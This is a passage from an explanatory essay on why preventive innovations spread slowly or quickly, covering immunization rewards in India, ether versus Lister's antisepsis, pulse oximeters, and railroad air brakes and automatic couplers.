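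By the end, 6 percent of young children were fully immunized in villages with neither reliable camps nor lentil rewards, compared with 18 percent in villages with reliable camps alone and 39 percent in villages with both. The first increase suggests that what had looked like reluctance was partly due to unreliable clinics. Present bias would predict the second increase, because a small reward today can offset a small inconvenience today and leave parents no reason to wait for next month's camp. But lentils are also valuable to a poor family, so the result would make sense without any bias.

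The rewards also lowered the cost of fully immunizing a child. *The incremental cost of improving immunization coverage in India*, a later study, puts the average cost per fully immunized child at $28 in camps with rewards and $56 in camps without them. Staff and transport cost much the same however many children come, so the cost per child falls as attendance rises. Still, about six in ten children in the villages with rewards had not completed the course.

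## Ether, antiseptic surgery and the pulse oximeter

Parents could hardly tell that deworming pills were working, partly because each had only a few children to watch. Surgeons should find the benefits of prevention easier to see, because they treat far more patients and have learned to notice how those patients fare. Yet surgical teams have adopted some innovations in months and others over decades. Ether, the first widely used anesthetic, reached most of the world within a year of its public demonstration in 1846. Antisepsis, the use of chemicals to kill germs in and around a wound, took about a generation to spread after the British surgeon Joseph Lister published his method in 1867. The pulse oximeter, a clip that continuously measures the oxygen in a patient's blood, is as preventive as antisepsis, but it became standard in American operating rooms within a few years in the 1980s.

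### How fast ether and antisepsis spread

*Slow Ideas*, by the surgeon Atul Gawande (2013), compares the spread of ether with that of antiseptic surgery. On October 16, 1846, a dentist named William Morton gave a vapor to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. The patient only muttered as a surgeon cut a tumor from his jaw. Morton wanted a patent and would not reveal what the vapor was, but the surgeon Henry Bigelow reported in November that it smelled of ether, which was all other doctors needed to know to try it themselves. Surgeons in Paris and London were using ether by mid-December, and surgeons in most regions of the world by the following June. Some critics called it a needless luxury, and clergymen objected to its use in childbirth, but within seven years virtually every hospital in America and Britain had adopted it.

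Infection was the leading cause of death among surgical patients and killed as many as half of those who had major operations. Lister, then working in Glasgow, read Louis Pasteur's evidence that microorganisms cause fermentation and decay, and concluded that they also made wounds rot. He knew that Carlisle had used carbolic acid to take the smell out of sewage, so he tried it on wounds. His first report covered eleven patients with compound fractures, in which the broken bone is exposed through torn skin. Two died, which was an excellent result for the time.

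Twenty years later, staff at the Boston hospital where Morton had demonstrated ether soaked their instruments in carbolic acid but still reused unsterilized sponges and operated in coats stiff with old blood, according to a surgeon who trained there. In *The 'New World of Surgery'*, the historian Michael Brown (2022) is wary of similar recollections from Scotland, because surgeons wrote them down after standards had changed. He also finds that British surgeons did not settle their dispute over antisepsis until at least the mid-1880s.

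Antisepsis spread slowly compared with ether, but not very slowly compared with hybrid corn, which took 13 years to reach nearly all the farmers in two Iowa communities. Of the two medical innovations, ether is the more unusual case.

### Gawande's explanation

Gawande rejects several explanations for why ether spread faster than antisepsis. Patients would pay for a better chance of survival as well as for painless surgery. Many surgeons found the idea of germs absurd, and they thought the same of a vapor that stopped people from feeling a knife. Both methods were also demanding. Antisepsis was fussy, and ether needed an inhaler that someone had to keep adjusting, so doctors created a new specialty.

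He is left with two differences. Pain was visible and immediate, while germs were invisible and did their damage well after the operation. Ether also made the surgeon's work better, because a quiet patient allowed time and care, while Lister's method made it worse, because even dilute carbolic acid burned the surgeon's hands. Ether was therefore a performance-improving innovation for the surgeon, who decided whether to use it, and antisepsis was a preventive one that mainly benefited the patient.

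The timing only partly supports the idea that burned hands slowed the adoption of antisepsis. Gawande describes surgeons working in a shower of carbolic acid, but Lister did not introduce his spray until 1871, four years after his first papers, so the spray can't explain the early resistance, although the acid was irritating from the start. Surgeons used the spray less during the 1880s, as antisepsis was gaining acceptance, and Lister's side had abandoned it by 1887. We would expect this if discomfort had been holding surgeons back, but bacteriology was also advancing quickly in those years.

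The first difference does less to explain another case in Gawande's article. Cholera is a very visible and frightening disease. In 1971 a doctor in an Indian refugee camp treated it with a drink of sugar, salt and water, and 3.6 percent of patients died instead of the usual 30 percent. A decade later, few people were using the drink. Gawande explains that a mother who tried it saw her child vomit more, and had to keep giving it for days. It spread in Bangladesh only after BRAC, a nonprofit, sent workers door to door to teach twelve million families to mix it.

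So the adopter has to see the problem and see the remedy work soon after trying it, as surgeons did with ether.

### What Lister's critics objected to

Historians of medicine give Lister's critics more credit than Gawande does. Worboys (2013) argues in *Joseph Lister and the performance of antiseptic surgery* that surgeons contested every part of Lister's system and had good reasons to, given what was known at the time.

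Some surgeons did not believe in germs. As late as 1880, an Irish surgeon told the British Medical Association that he "entirely disbelieved the germ-theory". But surgeons didn't have to believe in germs to use carbolic acid. Lister wrote in 1875 that a surgeon could blame a lifeless chemical ferment instead of germs, and the treatment would be exactly the same.

William Savory, one of the most prominent critics, objected that Lister looked only at the wound and ignored the patient's general health, which surgeons had long thought decided who recovered. Savory did not reject germ theory outright, but he asked why so many wounds healed well in the open air if the air was full of deadly germs. Lister's early theory could not explain this well. Lister's supporters blamed the resistance on old age, but Brown points out that Savory was less than five months older than Lister and that Sampson Gamgee,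 another leading critic, was a year younger.

Lister's technique also kept changing. He began with a putty containing carbolic acid, moved to a complicated layered dressing, and then added the spray. His followers saw steady improvement, but his critics concluded that the earlier versions must have been defective. A busy surgeon could reasonably have waited for the final version.

The technique was also hard to learn from print. Lister described 47 cases in detail over about ten years, down to the size of the rag, but the first reference book on antiseptic surgery did not appear until 1880. When other surgeons got poor results, Lister could say they had been careless, and he may often have been right, but this made it hard to show that the method itself had failed.

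The complexity of antisepsis may deserve more weight than Gawande gives it. Both methods were difficult, but only ether gave surgeons feedback quickly enough to learn from. Surgeons who gave too little ether found out at once, because the patient moved. If they hadn't soaked a suture properly, they found out days later, if at all, and couldn't tell which of a dozen steps had gone wrong.

Many of Lister's critics were trying to prevent infection too. Lawson Tait, a surgeon in Birmingham, relied on cleanliness and plain water, and in 1882 reported only three deaths in a hundred ovarian operations without any of Lister's methods. Other surgeons preferred zinc chloride or fresh air. They were choosing among rival forms of prevention, much as British naval officials had with lemons, vinegar and cider. They also tried Lister's methods early on. In 1868 and 1869, thirteen surgeons at London's ten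 main hospitals reported on carbolic acid in *The Lancet*. Some were enthusiastic, while others had already given it up.

Surgeons in continental Europe, especially Germany, accepted antisepsis more readily, partly because they were more used to taking ideas from the laboratory. Germs were just as invisible in Germany and the acid burned just as badly, so if German surgeons were much faster to adopt antisepsis, beliefs about evidence mattered as well as the two differences Gawande names. The historians don't give adoption rates for the two countries.

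### Sixteen deaths in 35 amputations

Lister's best-known figures, published in 1870, show that 16 of his 35 amputation patients (46 percent) died before he introduced antisepsis, and 6 of 40 (15 percent) died afterwards. He admitted that the numbers were too small for a satisfactory comparison, but if the true death rate had not changed, a gap this large would appear less than once in a hundred times.

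The problem was that Lister compared one period with another. The historian Ulrich Tröhler, in the James Lind Library's *Statistics and the British controversy about the effects of Joseph Lister's system*, compares Lister's results with those of the whole Glasgow Royal Infirmary, where Lister worked. These are the death rates after arm amputations, excluding fingers and wrists. Lister's antiseptic period began in 1867.

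| Year | Whole infirmary | Lister's wards | Lister's operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1864 | 25% | 57% | 7 |
| 1865 | 9% | no data | no data |
| 1866 | 35% | 60% | 5 |
| 1867 | 60% | 0% | 3 |
| 1868 | 59% | 0% | 3 |
| 1869 | 34% | 17% | 6 |

Lister wrote that he left out 1865 because the hospital's records were imperfect. That was a very good year for the infirmary, and Tröhler suspects that the records were a pretext. Death rates there had also swung widely for decades, from between 0 and 30 percent in the mid-1840s to peaks of 65 to 75 percent in the 1850s. Surgeons knew about these swings. Any treatment introduced during a bad spell will seem to work when the spell ends.

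But the bad spell in Glasgow had not ended. In 1867 and 1868 the infirmary as a whole lost about 60 percent of these patients, while all six of Lister's survived. If his patients had faced the same risk, the chance of all six surviving would have been 0.4^6, or about 0.4 percent. This comparison is better evidence than the before-and-after figures that made Lister famous, because it covers one hospital in the same years. But it includes only six of his operations, picked out because they went well, and Lister may have been amputating in milder cases than his colleagues.

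*The Lancet* repeatedly suggested that a teaching hospital try antisepsis in one ward and compare the results with those from its other wards. Nobody seems to have done this. In 1879 Savory was still complaining that Lister had produced no comparative statistics. According to McGill University's *No time for statistics*, a summary of work by the historian Thomas Schlich, Lister considered statistics a waste of his time and relied on case histories and laboratory results instead. Worboys thinks Lister was probably right that a well-told case would persuade his audience more than statistics would.

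Surgeons could not easily judge antisepsis from their own patients, because many patients survived without it and some died despite it. Suppose that antisepsis really cut the death rate from 46 to 15 percent, and that a surgeon tried it on five patients while treating five others in the old way. The chance of losing at least one of the antiseptic patients would be 1 − 0.85^5, or 56 percent, and the chance that the antiseptic group did no better than the other would be about 22 percent. Antisepsis was this hard to judge even with a very large effect on a harm far more common than drought.

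Even a successful case could look like a failure. Lister sometimes left a dressing on for a week, and he cheerfully admitted that his patients' wounds looked and smelled dirty. He said they were "surgically clean", but a visitor to the ward could not see that.

### A number and a tone

A patient under anesthesia can run short of oxygen within minutes, for example if the breathing tube goes into the esophagus or the gas supply fails. Anesthesiologists used to watch the patient's skin color, or take blood samples, which was slow. A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger and calculates the percentage of hemoglobin carrying oxygen, as the Wood Library-Museum's *Nellcor Pulse Oximeter* explains.

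The pulse oximeter does nothing for a patient who is breathing well, so it is a preventive innovation, but it spread very fast. In his memoir *Nellcor*, Steward (2021), an anesthesiologist who tested an early prototype, recalls that North American teams almost never measured blood oxygen continuously during surgery in 1982. The American company Nellcor began selling its N-100 oximeter in 1983. Steward writes that nearly every operating room on the continent had an oximeter by the end of 1986. That date is probably a little early, because he also quotes a forecast from a 1987 newsletter that there would be enough for every American operating room by the end of 1988. By either date, the oximeter spread much faster than antisepsis.

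In *Aoyagi's Legacy in the US*, Cooper (2021) tries to explain why a skeptical profession bought an expensive machine, the N-100 pulse oximeter, with so little evidence that it prevented harm. Cooper, a Harvard professor who worked on patient safety at the time, thinks that anesthesiologists badly wanted to stop guessing. The N-100 gave them one clear number, updated within a few heartbeats. It also sounded a tone with each pulse that dropped in pitch as the oxygen fell, so they could hear trouble while looking at something else. He suspects that stories of lucky rescues then passed from colleague to colleague. He adds that he has no data to prove any of this.

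The failure of earlier devices supports him. The Japanese engineer Takuo Aoyagi described the principle of the pulse oximeter in 1974. *Takuo Aoyagi, Ph.D., American Society of Anesthesiologists Honorary Member* (Hannenberg, 2021) reports that the first Japanese model was a commercial disappointment and that work on it stopped in 1975. Hewlett-Packard began selling an ear oximeter in 1976, but it was bulky, awkward to attach and never caught on in operating rooms. These devices were meant to prevent the same harm as the N-100, so their preventive purpose alone can't explain their failure. The N-100 needed no calibration, and an anesthesiologist could clip it on and get a reading from the first patient of the day. Nellcor also advertised it heavily, while nobody advertised carbolic acid on anything like the same scale.

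The oximeter helped most by showing anesthesiologists low oxygen long before a patient came to harm. In a large Danish trial, staff with oximeters found low oxygen in about one patient in 13. Anesthesia may have contributed to the deaths of only seven of the trial's 20,802 patients, or about one in 3,000. An anesthesiologist could go for years without a death that an oximeter might have prevented, but would see the oximeter detect low oxygen every few days. Anesthesiologists were mostly seeing the danger rather than the oximeter's benefit, but that danger had previously been nearly as hidden as Lister's germs.

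### Lawsuits, standards and insurance discounts

American anesthesiologists also had a financial reason to worry about rare accidents. Eichhorn (2020), in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*, recalls that in the early 1980s anesthesiologists made up 3 percent of the doctors at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for more than 12 percent of malpractice payouts. In 1982 a national television program warned that 6,000 people would die or suffer brain damage from anesthesia. Tinker and colleagues (1989), in *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps*, had reviewers read past malpractice claims. Claims for injuries that the reviewers thought more monitoring could have prevented had cost 11 times as much as the others.

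Harvard's anesthesia departments responded in 1985 with written standards for monitoring patients, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) adopted similar ones in October 1986. Both groups deliberately called them standards rather than guidelines. A doctor who ignored a standard and injured a patient was almost certain to lose in court.

The oximeter seems to have spread before these standards required it. The 1986 version only "encouraged" oximetry, and the ASA did not require it until 1989. Steward dates the requirement to 1986, but Eichhorn and Cooper, who both helped write the Harvard standards, give 1989. Cooper explains that he and his colleagues left the oximeter out at first because few doctors had used one, and a fight over it might have defeated the whole idea of a standard. By 1989, he thinks, almost every anesthesiologist was already using one. Some may have bought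 one early because they expected the requirement, as the ASA's committee certainly did.

Insurers rewarded anesthesiologists more directly. Turpin (1990), in *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*, describes a 1987 Massachusetts agreement that gave them 15 or 20 percent off their premiums if they followed the ASA standards and, where appropriate, used an oximeter and a capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath. The insurer also began to rate anesthesiologists as lower risk. Together, the discount and the new rating cut the yearly premium for one type of policy from $24,268 to about $16,200 by July 1988. A Texas insurer raised its discount for following the standards from 6 percent in 1987 to 25 percent, and one in Louisiana made oximeters compulsory.

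Like the lentils given for vaccinations in Rajasthan, the discount was a reward that people received whether or not any harm occurred. But oximeters were already spreading quickly when the first discounts appeared, so the discounts can't have started the spread. They probably mattered more for the last holdouts. Pierce (1987), in *Good News and Bad News on Safety*, complained that some anesthesiologists still used no instruments at all and often left the room while a machine kept the patient breathing.

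Malpractice claims did fall. *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining* (Pierce, 1989) reports that the Massachusetts insurer received 27 major claims for lack of oxygen in the eighteen months before the end of 1986, and none in 1988. Turpin's figures for the same insurer show a smaller drop, from a starting average of six to eight claims a year. Insurers must have had some confidence that the improvement was real, since they cut their prices.

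Whether oximeters caused it is less clear. Pierce believed that standards and monitors deserved much of the credit, but noted that people were hotly debating the question and that training had improved too. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a review for the US government's health research agency, adds safer drugs as another possible cause. Harvard's hospitals had no major accidents in some 280,000 anesthetics after August 1985, but their standards did not yet require oximeters, so the device can't fully explain that record.

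### The Danish trial

The best test of the pulse oximeter came after it was in use. In 1993 Moller and colleagues published a trial that randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients in Denmark to care with or without a pulse oximeter, in the operating room and during recovery. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring*, a research review by Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues (2014), gives the main results.

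| Result | With oximeter | Without oximeter |
|---|---|---|
| Staff detected low oxygen | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| One or more complications | 10% | 9.4% |
| Died in hospital | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The first row shows more episodes of low oxygen among patients with oximeters because staff without them relied on blood tests and signs such as skin color, and missed nearly all the episodes. Staff with oximeters also acted on what they found, for instance by giving more oxygen. Yet their patients had about as many complications and deaths as the others, and stayed in the hospital just as long. The one encouraging difference was that signs of poor blood supply to the heart appeared in 12 patients with oximeters and 26 without, but with so many outcomes to compare, that could easily be luck.

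The readings do help staff to keep patients' oxygen up. Cote, Rolf and Liu (1991), in *Single-blind study of combined pulse oximetry and capnography in children*, attached oximeters to all the children in their study but hid the readings of some from the staff. Major drops in oxygen affected 31 children whose readings were hidden and 12 whose readings were visible. But nobody has shown that fewer drops lead to fewer injuries, and most short drops may do no harm. Blood-oxygen readings can improve without injuries becoming rarer, just as an AI model's score on an automated test of its behavior can improve without the model causing less harm.

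Pedersen and colleagues reviewed five trials with about 23,000 patients in all and found no evidence that oximeters improved the outcome of anesthesia. They point out that the Danish trial was large enough to detect a fall in complications from 9.5 to 8 percent, so a big general benefit is unlikely, at least in hospitals with standards as high as Denmark's.

The trial was much too small to test the benefit that worried insurers, which was the prevention of rare disasters. Of the seven deaths that anesthesia may have caused, three were in the oximeter group and four in the other. Suppose that oximeters cut such deaths in half, from *p*₁ = 4 to *p*₂ = 2 in every 10,000 patients. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this by the usual standard, a trial would need in each group roughly

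*n* = 7.85 (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This comes to about 118,000 patients per group, or eleven times as many as in the Danish trial. So even if the oximeter prevents a good share of anesthesia deaths, the trial would probably have missed the effect.

The ASA had already required oximeters for about four years when the Danish results appeared. Lister's figures suggested that antisepsis prevented two-thirds of deaths after amputation, but many of his colleagues were unmoved. Nellcor had no comparable evidence for its oximeters, yet they sold very quickly. The two cases are more than a century apart, and Lister's colleagues had no insurers offering them discounts, but the strength of the evidence about lives saved clearly did not determine how quickly doctors adopted either innovation.

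The Danish anesthesiologists' own opinions may explain more. Only 18 percent thought an oximeter had ever helped them avoid something serious, but 80 percent felt more secure using one. That sense of security benefited the doctor in every operation, even when nothing went wrong, much as ether benefited the surgeon by keeping the patient quiet. Pedersen and colleagues doubt that anyone will now run a larger trial, since many anesthesiologists in rich countries would refuse to work without an oximeter.

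## Air brakes and automatic couplers on American railroads

Anesthesiologists who bought pulse oximeters felt more secure and soon got a discount on their insurance. When a railroad company bought safer equipment for its freight trains in the 1880s, it mostly protected its brakemen, who faced the danger of joining the cars together and setting the brakes by hand.

Two inventions could have made this work much safer. George Westinghouse patented an air brake in 1869, and Eli Janney patented an automatic coupler in 1873. American railroads had air brakes on nearly all their passenger trains by 1877, but in 1889 fewer than one freight car in twelve had them. The brake prevented accidents on both kinds of train, so a general reluctance to pay for prevention can't explain why freight cars got it so much later.

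### Working between the cars

The usual freight coupler was the link and pin. Each car had a bar at either end with a socket in it. As one car rolled toward another, a brakeman stood between them, guided an iron link into the socket and dropped a pin through it. To separate the cars, he stepped between them again and pulled the pin out. The bars could crush his hand if he was slow or if they stood at different heights. According to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*, brakemen could recognize one another from a distance by their missing fingers.

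Janney thought of his coupler when he hooked the fingers of one hand into those of the other. The couplers on two cars locked together when the cars met, and a brakeman could release them without standing between the cars.

Braking was even deadlier than coupling. To slow a freight train, brakemen climbed along the tops of the moving cars and turned a hand brake on each one. Some fell or hit bridges and other overhead obstructions. Around 1890, coupling killed 1.73 trainmen per thousand each year and braking killed 3.25 per thousand, according to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*. McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, reports that in 1893 accidents of all kinds injured one trainman in nine and killed one in 115.

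With an air brake, the engineer could stop the whole train from the locomotive. In Westinghouse's first design, the engineer worked the brakes directly by sending compressed air down a pipe that ran the length of the train. If the train came apart, the pipe broke and the brakes were useless. Usselman (1984), in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, explains how the later "automatic" brake solved this. Pressure in the pipe keeps the brakes off, and each car carries its own tank of compressed air. When the engineer lets air out of the pipe, a valve on each car sends air from the tank to the brake. A break in the pipe has the same effect, so the brakes come on if the train comes apart.

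### Why passenger trains came first

By 1889, 95 percent of passenger locomotives and 92 percent of passenger cars had the automatic brake, which protected the railroads' customers. Newspapers covered train wrecks in lurid detail, and some Americans refused to travel by train. According to Usselman, the public campaign for railroad safety began with passengers, and people became concerned about freight trains only after the air brake was invented.

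The air brake also helped passenger trains go faster. Webb, in *The Economics Of Railroad Construction*, considered it absolutely unsafe to run them at high speed without one. So on passenger trains the air brake was partly a performance-improving innovation, and the company benefited from the added speed on every trip.

Passenger trains got the new coupler first too. The Pittsburgh, Fort Wayne and Chicago Railway tested Janney's design in 1874 and fitted it to 152 passenger cars within four years, while its 5,000 freight cars kept the link and pin. Its parent company, the Pennsylvania Railroad, chose the Janney coupler for passenger cars in 1876, partly because the owner of a rival design charged a license fee of $100 per car. The Pennsylvania's 13,697 freight cars also kept the link and pin.

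### What a brakeman's death cost the company

Aldrich writes that accidents to workers were "cheap" for American employers. A death cost a railroad perhaps $200. Courts usually refused damages if the worker had knowingly accepted the risk or was partly at fault, or if a fellow employee had caused the injury. Surveys from about 1900 found that only about half of worker deaths led to any payment, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

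This gave railroads little reason to buy safer equipment, as a rough calculation shows. At the death rates above, coupling and braking killed about 5 of every 1,000 trainmen a year. With about 180,000 trainmen, that is 900 deaths a year, which at $200 each would have cost the whole industry $180,000. The reformer Lorenzo Coffin was repeatedly told that new brakes and couplers would cost $25 million to $30 million. At 5 percent, the interest on even $25 million would have been $1.25 million a year, about seven times the cost of the deaths.

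In 1908 Congress made it much easier for railroad workers to win damages, and the cost of a death rose to about $2,000. At that price the same 900 deaths would have cost $1.8 million a year, more than the interest on the equipment. The equipment could not have prevented all of those deaths, and the calculation leaves out nonfatal injuries and any savings in running the trains. But the comparison suggests that railroads could have had a strong financial reason to protect brakemen if the law had made them pay for more of the harm.

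Railroads may also have paid for the danger through higher wages, if brakemen demanded more for risky work. This would have given a company some reason to make the work safer. But a railroad that equipped only its own freight cars could not have offered its brakemen a safe job, because they would still have had to handle other railroads' cars.

### A few good cars in a bad train

By 1885 American railroads owned more than 800,000 freight cars. The railroads constantly exchanged the cars so that nobody had to unload a shipment every time it moved from one company's line to another's. A new coupler therefore had to work with whatever coupler was on the next car.

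If a share *q* of all cars have the new coupler and trains mix cars at random, both cars will have it in only *q*² of couplings. That is one coupling in a hundred when a tenth of cars have it, and one in four when half do. The first railroads to convert would have paid the full price per car for almost none of the benefit.

The air brake has the same problem in a worse form, because the air has to pass through every car on its way to the back. In a long train with its cars in random order, the average number of cars the engineer can brake before reaching the first unequipped one is

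*q* / (1 − *q*)

In a long train with cars in random order, the average number of cars the locomotive can brake is one if half of all cars have the air brake, and nine if 90 percent do. Yard workers could put the equipped cars together behind the locomotive, but sorting them took time. A company could not learn much by trying the brake on a few cars scattered around the country. New security standards for the web have a similar problem, since both websites and browsers must support them.

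The early adopters of the brake fit this explanation well. The Central Pacific, Union Pacific, Santa Fe and Northern Pacific were all using air brakes on freight trains by about 1883. These western lines crossed mountains, where good brakes were especially useful, and Usselman adds that common ownership helped them act together. By 1891, 75 to 80 percent of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes, according to Stanford University's online notes to a history of the western railroads.

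A brakeman's death presumably cost the Northern Pacific about as little as it cost an eastern railroad, so low accident costs didn't stop a company from buying air brakes when it had other reasons to want them. But because accidents cost so little, a company without such reasons had little to gain from the brakes. The Pennsylvania Railroad, for example, bought air brakes for its livestock cars, which carried valuable cargo, well before it bought them for its other freight cars.

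The economic historian Albert Fishlow suggested that railroads were rational to wait, because air brakes raised productivity much less than innovations such as steel rails. Usselman replies that this may be right in hindsight, but managers at the time didn't know what the brake would do for their business. In 1884, for example, officials of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad were exchanging letters about whether faster freight trains would be worth having. Even if waiting was rational for the companies, it could still have been very bad for brakemen, whose deaths barely affected the companies' accounts.

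### The Burlington trials

The managers who oversaw the design and repair of railroad cars were the people best placed to agree on common equipment. They had formed the Master Car Builders' Association in 1867, but for years they raised the question of couplers at meetings and then put it off. Inventors had patented more than 4,000 couplers by 1887, and having so many choices made the decision harder.

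The association finally began testing couplers in 1885, and two years later it chose the Janney type as its standard. In 1888 the coupler's manufacturer gave up part of the patent so that competitors could make compatible couplers without paying a fee. These decisions removed two obstacles, the lack of a standard and the fear of depending on one supplier. But the standard was only a recommendation, and in 1888 less than a tenth of the country's nearly one million freight cars had safety couplers. Invention & Technology concludes that everybody was apparently waiting for everyone else.

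The association held public brake trials on the Burlington line in 1886 and 1887, which revealed a serious fault in the Westinghouse brake. When the engineer let air out at the front of a long freight train, the pressure took a long time to fall at the back. The front cars slowed while the rear cars were still rolling into them, and the shocks could be violent. Managers of several western railroads had already complained about these shocks. The delay mattered less on passenger trains because they were shorter.

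Westinghouse applied for a patent on a faster brake in November 1886, between the two trials. *Fluid-Pressure Automatic-Brake Mechanism* describes it as meant particularly for "trains of considerable length." By the fall of 1887 he had a version with a wider pipe and a new valve. An emergency stop now sent a shock wave down the pipe almost instantly, and the valve on each car let air out of the pipe on the spot, so the air no longer had to travel to the front of the train.

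Some railroads responded at once. A newspaper report from November 1887, reproduced by ExplorePAHistory, describes a Cleveland railroad that had just built 25 freight cars with the brake. On a test run, the train stopped several times from twenty miles an hour within about six car lengths.

The trials make the railroads' delay look more excusable. Eighteen years passed between Westinghouse's first patent and this demonstration, but for most of that time the brake did not work well on long freight trains. The railroads' record after 1887 is a fairer test of how they responded to a preventive innovation. By then, reformers were already asking for a law.

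### The campaign for a federal law

Coffin, the reformer who had been told about the cost, was an Iowa farmer and part-time preacher. After seeing a brakeman's hand crushed between two cars, he spent years writing articles about such accidents and speaking to churches and railroad officials. He won a safety law in Iowa, but according to American Heritage's *Lorenzo Coffin*, all the railroads ignored it.

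Other states had also passed laws, which may have done harm. McChord (1913), in *Prevention of Railroad Accidents*, argues that these laws led railroads to adopt different couplers in different states, which made coupling more dangerous when the cars met. McChord was a member of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal agency that regulated railroads and later enforced the national law, so he had some reason to favor federal rules. But railroads did report 47 styles of coupler in use in the year to June 1891.

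The ICC strengthened the case for a law by publishing its first accident statistics in 1889–1890. Railroad managers could easily blame one mangled hand on bad luck or carelessness, but national totals made the pattern hard to dismiss. President Benjamin Harrison used the figures in his messages to Congress and compared the danger of railroad work to that "of a soldier in time of war."

McDonald describes the brakemen's unions as strong supporters of safety legislation, while Invention & Technology calls them surprisingly passive. The railroad companies generally opposed a law because of its cost and likely effect on their operations. The House approved the final bill 181 to 85, and Harrison signed it on March 2, 1893, two days before he left office.

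The Safety Appliance Act dealt with both main obstacles. From January 1, 1898, every car in interstate traffic had to have couplers that joined automatically on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. Each train also had to have enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed without help from brakemen. Because all railroads had the same deadline, none had to worry about converting alone. A railroad that had equipped enough of its own cars could also refuse cars from other lines that lacked compatible brakes.

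Congress also raised the cost of accidents. A worker injured by unlawful equipment no longer counted as having accepted the risk, even if he knew about it and stayed in the job. Each violation carried a $100 penalty. Coffin had heard that equipping a million freight cars would cost $25 million to $30 million, or $25 to $30 per car. By that estimate, a single penalty was more than the cost of equipping the car. Unlike a seat-belt law, which makes people protect themselves, this law made companies protect their workers.

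### Seven years and seven months

The railroads missed the deadline. Many blamed the depression of the mid-1890s for leaving them without money for brakes, and in December 1897 the ICC gave them two more years. It later added another seven months, so the requirements did not take full effect until August 1, 1900.

Four days after that, a brakeman named Johnson tried to couple a locomotive to a dining car at Promontory, Utah. Both had automatic couplers, but the locomotive's was a Janney and the dining car's was an older type called a Miller hook, and the two would not connect. Johnson had to go between them, and he lost a hand.

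A lower court ruled that the Southern Pacific had obeyed the law because each vehicle had an automatic coupler. In *Johnson v. Southern Pacific Company* (1904), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling and held that the couplers had to work with each other. If the lower court's ruling had stood, every railroad could have complied without making its brakemen safe.

### How much the law added

ICC figures show how the equipment spread. They cover locomotives and cars together, except for the figure for 1898, which covers cars only.

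| Year | Automatic couplers | Train brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 8% | under 12% |
| 1893 | about 23% | no figure |
| 1898 | 68% | no figure |
| 1903 | 98.5% | 81% |
| 1910 | 99.3% | over 98% |

The share of cars with automatic couplers had nearly tripled in the four years before the law passed. Aldrich writes that railroads began to install the new equipment after 1888 because it raised productivity as well as safety. Usselman thinks most railroads equipped their freight trains only after finding ways to act together as an industry. If so, the law may only have sped up a change already under way.

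The earlier trend gives a rough idea of what might have happened without a law. When an innovation spreads along a regular S-shaped curve, the odds (the share that has adopted divided by the share that has not) grow by a constant factor each year. The odds for automatic couplers rose from about 0.087 in 1889 to 0.3 in 1893, or about 36 percent a year. At that pace, adoption would have reached 58 percent by 1898 and 87 percent by 1903. It would not have reached the actual 1903 level of 98.5 percent until about 1910.

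On this estimate, the law made only a modest difference by 1898 and then brought completion forward by about seven years. The trend rests on only two data points and could easily be off by several years. The estimate also probably understates the law's effect. Congress was holding hearings from 1890, and some railroads may have bought couplers early because they expected a requirement. The depression might also have slowed voluntary buying after 1893.

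Those last few years matter more than they would for most innovations because of the *q*² problem. Between 1893 and 1898, the share of vehicles with automatic couplers rose from 23 to 68 percent. Injuries per trainman should have fallen by 43 percent if only couplings between two equipped vehicles were safe, or by 58 percent if the danger was proportional to the share of vehicles without automatic couplers. They actually fell by 36 percent, from 49 to 31 per thousand trainmen, according to the figures McDonald reproduces.

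Coupling injuries then dropped from 28 per thousand trainmen in 1899 to 11 in 1901, as the final deadline passed. The timing is good evidence that the law helped. The evidence is weaker for American Heritage's claim that the law cut casualties by 60 percent in the year after it was signed. McDonald's figures show that coupling accidents fell 37 percent that year, but railroads also employed 11 percent fewer trainmen and did not yet have to install any of the required equipment.

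Britain, where the American law did not apply, provides another comparison. Between about 1890 and 1901, the death rate from coupling fell by a fifth among British trainmen and by more than half among American trainmen. British railroads had been much safer to begin with, so they had less room to improve.

The evidence on brakes is more mixed. Congress had required a coupler on every car, but brakes on only a "sufficient" number of cars. By June 1903 couplers were almost universal, while only 81 percent of vehicles had train brakes. This gap is what one would expect if the law was driving adoption. But Congress had only just replaced "sufficient" with a minimum of half the cars in each train, and 81 percent is far above that. Many railroads must have been buying brakes for reasons other than the law. The ICC later raised the minimum to 75 percent and then, in 1910, to 85 percent.

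The law also required railroads to keep the equipment working, which a voluntary standard would not have done. In 1904, federal inspectors found defects in 312 of every 1,000 cars they examined. By 1911, with more inspectors, the number had fallen to 45.

### Heavier trains and costlier accidents

McChord compares coupling accidents in 1893 with those in 1911, adjusting for the number of locomotives and cars in use. Deaths per million vehicles fell from 333 to 87, and injuries from 8,675 to 1,236. He also argues that the railroads gained a great deal, because the heavier cars and longer trains of 1911 would have been impossible with the old equipment. The average train carried 184 tons in 1893 and 383 in 1911.

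If McChord is right, railroad managers resisted something that would have made them money. Fishlow's estimate of small productivity gains suggests that McChord was exaggerating. Most of the gains may also have come only once nearly every car had the equipment, so that no company could have earned them by acting alone.

The railroads used some of their new protection to produce more, as the farmers in Odisha did when they planted flood-tolerant rice and then bought more fertilizer. Between about 1890 and 1901, the death rate among American trainmen from coupling and braking fell from about 5.0 to 2.8 per thousand, but the rate from all other causes rose from roughly 3.5 to 4.5. Longer and heavier trains may have contributed to the rise.

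Aldrich finds that railroad workers' death rates began to decline steadily only after 1910, and attributes the change mainly to accidents becoming more expensive. The 1908 liability law had made a death about ten times as expensive, and states had begun to require compensation for injured workers in other industries. Large companies then suddenly became interested in safety, set up safety departments, and looked for dangers that no law yet covered.

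## Encrypted websites and signed domain names

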